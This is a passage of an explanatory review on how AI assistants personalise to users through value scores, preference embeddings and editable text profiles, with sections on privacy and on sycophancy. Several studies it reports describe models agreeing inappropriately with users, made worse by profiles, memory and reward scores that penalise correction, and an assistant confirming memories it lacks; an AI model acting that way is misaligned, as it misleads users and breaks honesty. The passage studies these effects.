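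In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) show that a score can reward behaviour its name doesn't suggest. They had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and those for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position.

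The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, using a language model to score its answers according to these instructions. For comparison, they repeated the training with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. They measured how often the trained models agreed inappropriately, by going along with a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction or qualification. Across 20 values, this rate averaged 39.9% when training favoured the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 percentage points.

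These effects are modest, and the researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to reward agreement. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. So a score for supportiveness doesn't necessarily reward agreement, but Ines can't tell from the name whether it does.

Scores with different names can also measure almost the same thing. Eldagla and colleagues computed directions for 11 named concepts in a reward model's embedding. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means identical. If a settings page offered both, raising one by a point and lowering the other by a point would shift the overall direction only a fifth as much as either change alone. By one measure of independence, the 11 concepts amounted to about 3.5 separate ones.

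Neither study tests a score for honesty itself. A developer who offers one should at least check how it ranks a confident wrong answer against a hesitant right one, and blunt criticism against empty praise.

### Labels for learned directions

Naming learned reward features one by one would be pointless because the individual features have no fixed meaning. Eldagla and colleagues instead tried to label the direction that all users share, which the data do determine. For a label such as "repetition", they had a language model write pairs of responses, one high and one low in repetition, and averaged the differences between their embeddings to get a concept vector. The cosine between this vector and the shared direction measures how closely they align.

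On Community Alignment, the shared direction aligned with seven of the 11 concepts more strongly than random directions did. Five of these, including confidence and formatting, remained after the researchers removed the part that came from the pretrained reward model.

However, the labels depended on which model wrote the contrasting texts. When a second model wrote texts for six of the concepts from the same prompts, the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine of only 0.67. The cosine was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, which means the two repetition vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. Both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. Sampling noise doesn't explain the difference, because vectors computed from two halves of the same model's texts had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. For repetition, perhaps one model repeated phrases while the other restated ideas.

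Whether a settings page lists repetition as something Ines likes or dislikes might therefore depend on which model the developer used to write the examples. If she asked for less repetition and the developer subtracted a concept vector from her direction, the result could also depend on which model wrote the texts behind that vector.

The alignments were also weak, with cosines of about 0.03 to 0.08, but two directions can be almost perpendicular and still rank answers similarly, because embeddings vary much more along some directions than others. In the same study, the shared direction for Community Alignment had a cosine of only 0.05 with the base reward model's scoring direction, yet the two directions' scores had a correlation of 0.75. It would be safer to label a direction by using it to score new answers from several models and seeing which score highest.

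Ines can't read a preference embedding, although replacing her z with a random one can show whether z drives behaviour. To correct it, she has to make new choices or delete old ones and wait for the system to recompute z. Radlinski and colleagues note that many recommenders give people only indirect control, through their past ratings. They also cite work that trains embeddings with attributes that people can adjust directly, but someone has to decide in advance which attributes to expose.

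### Personas that match their users

Anyone can read a written profile, but it may be inaccurate. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare SynthesizeMe's personas with what PRISM participants said they wanted. Personas written by larger models matched better. They report strong matches in 26.5% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model, 50.2% for the 8-billion model and 56.1% for the 70-billion model.

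For the two larger models, random pairings matched 46% to 47% of the time, and only the largest model's lead over random pairing was statistically significant. Many of the personas and statements must be generic, since a persona that mentions clear, accurate answers would suit most people in PRISM. If the judge always recognises a persona that captures something individual and treats all the others like random pairings, then about 18% of the largest model's personas and about 7% of the 8-billion-parameter model's captured something individual.

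A persona can also match its user without improving predictions. The 70-billion-parameter model had the personas that matched their users best, but with this model on PRISM, the persona alone left the prompted judge at 53.8% accuracy, no better than with no information about the user. Selected past choices did improve accuracy. Ines could therefore agree with everything in her persona without having seen the past choices that were improving the predictions.

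Profiles can also omit important preferences. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) replaces a recommender's embeddings with profiles that a language model writes from people's reviews. It reports that these profiles miss preferences that people seldom mention. Most contain only likes, because the average rating in the data is 4 out of 5. A profile made this way would probably leave out the airline that Ines refuses to fly, and she is less likely to notice a missing sentence than a false one.

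Even an accurate profile has no effect if the model that receives it can't use it. Agents often failed to follow a user's preference even when the conversation stated it in plain words. In the PLUS experiments by Nam and colleagues, trained summaries also did little to help a reward model that hadn't learned from them, though that model might have judged answers badly with any input.

### The case for profiles that people can correct

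Radlinski and colleagues argue that a recommender should represent each user as a short text and personalise from that text alone. If a hidden vector also affects the results, correcting the text fixes only part of the problem. The text also has to be short enough for someone to check, which limits how much it can hold.

Radlinski and colleagues' main example is an invented user who likes *The Shawshank Redemption* and dislikes *Saving Private Ryan*. A system might conclude that this person likes films about prison and dislikes those about the Second World War. The user corrects the summary to say that they dislike violence unless the cinematography is great. The ratings fit both explanations, and it could take many more to tell them apart, but the user can do so in one sentence. A person can also edit the text to remove a passing interest, or to ask for the films they would like to watch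 more often instead of the ones they usually watch. The paper claims only that recommendations could be good and also open to correction, not that they would become much more accurate.

The usual reply is that some preferences are hard to put into words, and Radlinski and colleagues themselves provide much of the evidence for this. In recorded conversations, people described their taste in films loosely and rarely mentioned actors or directors. A word such as "funny" means different things to different people. People's stated preferences may also be inconsistent with their choices.

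Radlinski and colleagues suggest letting people select or edit ready-made phrases, because recognising a good description is easier than writing one. They also suggest separating the preferences a user has confirmed from those the system has only inferred. This seems a sensible answer to many of the hard cases. If Ines keeps rejecting answers that praise her question, the system could add "dislikes being praised for asking" to the inferred part, and she could confirm it even if she had never noticed the pattern.

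Ryan and colleagues think past choices carry nuances of taste that personas miss, which may partly explain why the choices helped the 70-billion-parameter judge more.

### What happens after an edit

Radlinski and colleagues report that in early information-filtering systems, people's edits to their profiles did not improve the results. They think the profiles' keyword format may have been the reason.

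*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated edits to text profiles used for film recommendations. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a profile from a person's viewing history, and the researchers then added a sentence stating a preference, such as not wanting to see films where the dog dies. They compared the rankings of 100 films, half of which had the relevant feature, before and after the edit. The test covered ten users, with edits for 19 genres and 75 content warnings.

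The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the chance that a film with the feature ranks above a film without it.

| How the system ranks films | Profile asks for more | Profile asks for fewer |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scores each film | +4.8 | −2.7 |
| Similarity between embeddings of the profile and the film | +6.4 | +4.7 |
| A language model that is told which films have the feature | +13.0 | −16.8 |

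The language model moved films in the right direction for 89 of the 94 features on requests for more films with that feature, and for 76 on requests for fewer, but the average shifts were small. Ranking by similarity failed badly on requests for fewer. The profile was readable and clearly drove the ranking, but these edits produced more of what the user wanted to avoid, apparently because a profile containing "no horror" is closer to horror films than one that never mentions horror.

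The last row helps explain the small shifts. For content warnings, telling the model which films had the feature increased the drop from 1.7 to 17.2 points. The model seems to have interpreted the request correctly but lacked information about which films it covered. A request to avoid films where the dog dies changed the ranking by only 0.1 points. Ines could have the same trouble with her airline if a search result lists one of its flights under a partner's name.

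Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, perhaps because the rewrite removed older statements that conflicted with the new one. Side effects were mostly small. The largest occurred when the profile stated a preference for more of a feature and the film the person actually watched next had that feature. That film fell by 3.4 places among the 50 films with the feature.

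The study's 940 tests of each kind of request all reuse the same ten people, so its significance tests overstate how certain the results are. The researchers also adjusted the added sentences to work well and excluded 53 content warnings that the model often refused or misread. No users judged whether they got what they wanted. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit PLUS summaries but don't test this, so there is still little evidence on what happens when real people correct an agent's profile of them.

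### What a representation reveals

If Ines can read her profile, so can anyone else who obtains it. If it mentions her blood pressure tablets, it reveals a health condition directly. Even her rule about length gives some evidence about her health. Suppose 10% of users have a chronic illness, and 80% of those users want full detail on medical questions, compared with 30% of everyone else. Learning that Ines wants full detail then raises the probability that she has a chronic illness from 10% to 23%.

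That inference doesn't depend on whether a sentence, a weight or an embedding records the preference. Anyone who has both Ines's embedding and the reward network can predict her choices, even though the embedding's numbers mean nothing on their own. They could enter pairs of answers about religion or politics and see which answer in each pair the network scores higher for her. Ines doesn't have the network, so she can't check what her embedding reveals. Two weights on helpfulness and verbosity reveal much less because they hold so little information.

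The stored evidence may be more sensitive than the representation. A developer who keeps Ines's past choices to refit her weights or embedding later also keeps the questions she asked. A written profile can work without them, and Radlinski and colleagues suggest that people could keep their own profile and decide which services to share it with. It is also easier to delete information from text. Ines can remove one sentence from her profile, but removing a medical question from an embedding means deleting the choice and recomputing z, and the shared network may still retain what it learned from her.

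Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training any model that depends on the user. That protects people, but it could remove the medical exception that Ines cares about most. They don't measure how much their summaries or VPL's embeddings reveal, so the comparison between the two rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

### When the agent agrees too much

A profile can also affect answers in ways that nobody would predict from reading it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether information about a user makes assistants more likely to agree when they shouldn't. They gave fourteen models 3,298 messages, with and without personal information in the prompt. Each message was designed to draw inappropriate agreement from an assistant talking to a particular synthetic user.

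| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation in that user's character | +3.5 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.4 points |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 points |

Placing a profile directly before the message raised the rate by roughly a third from a baseline of about 22%. The increase ranged across models from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, which suggests that the profile's content matters and not just the presence of extra text.

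The messages suited particular users, so a matching profile may have given the models reasons, some of them possibly good, to side with the user. For example, a profile showing that the user is a nurse might make some of her claims more credible, but the researchers decided in advance which claims deserved correction. They describe the experiment as a stress test, and it doesn't show how often assistants side with users in ordinary use.

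*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also finds that memory profiles are associated with more agreement, though not in every model. Llama 4 Scout showed no such effect, possibly because it is poor at building profiles. The paper suggests that models often personalise by mirroring the user's views, which easily turns into flattery.

An assistant that stores memories may also confirm a memory it doesn't have, a risk that *OP-Bench* (2026) includes in its tests. If Ines writes "As I told you, my doctor says grapefruit is fine", the agent should check its record before agreeing.

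These experiments all put text in the prompt, but reward vectors and embeddings learned from choices could have a similar problem. In the human preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, people chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, often because the user was right. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal claim, people still chose the more agreeable answer more often in Chatbot Arena, by 23 percentage points, but slightly less often in Community Alignment, by 2 points. If Ines tends to choose answers that take her side in quarrels, an embedding could learn to agree with her, and she couldn't correct it by deleting a sentence from a profile.

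Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. Ines could also leave her opinions out of her profile and describe only how she wants answers written, which would give the model less to agree with. Adding a line such as "tell me when I'm wrong" might help too. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the message signalled that the user was closed to disagreement, and 14% of the time when it signalled openness. However, the study tested openness only in the message, not in a profile.
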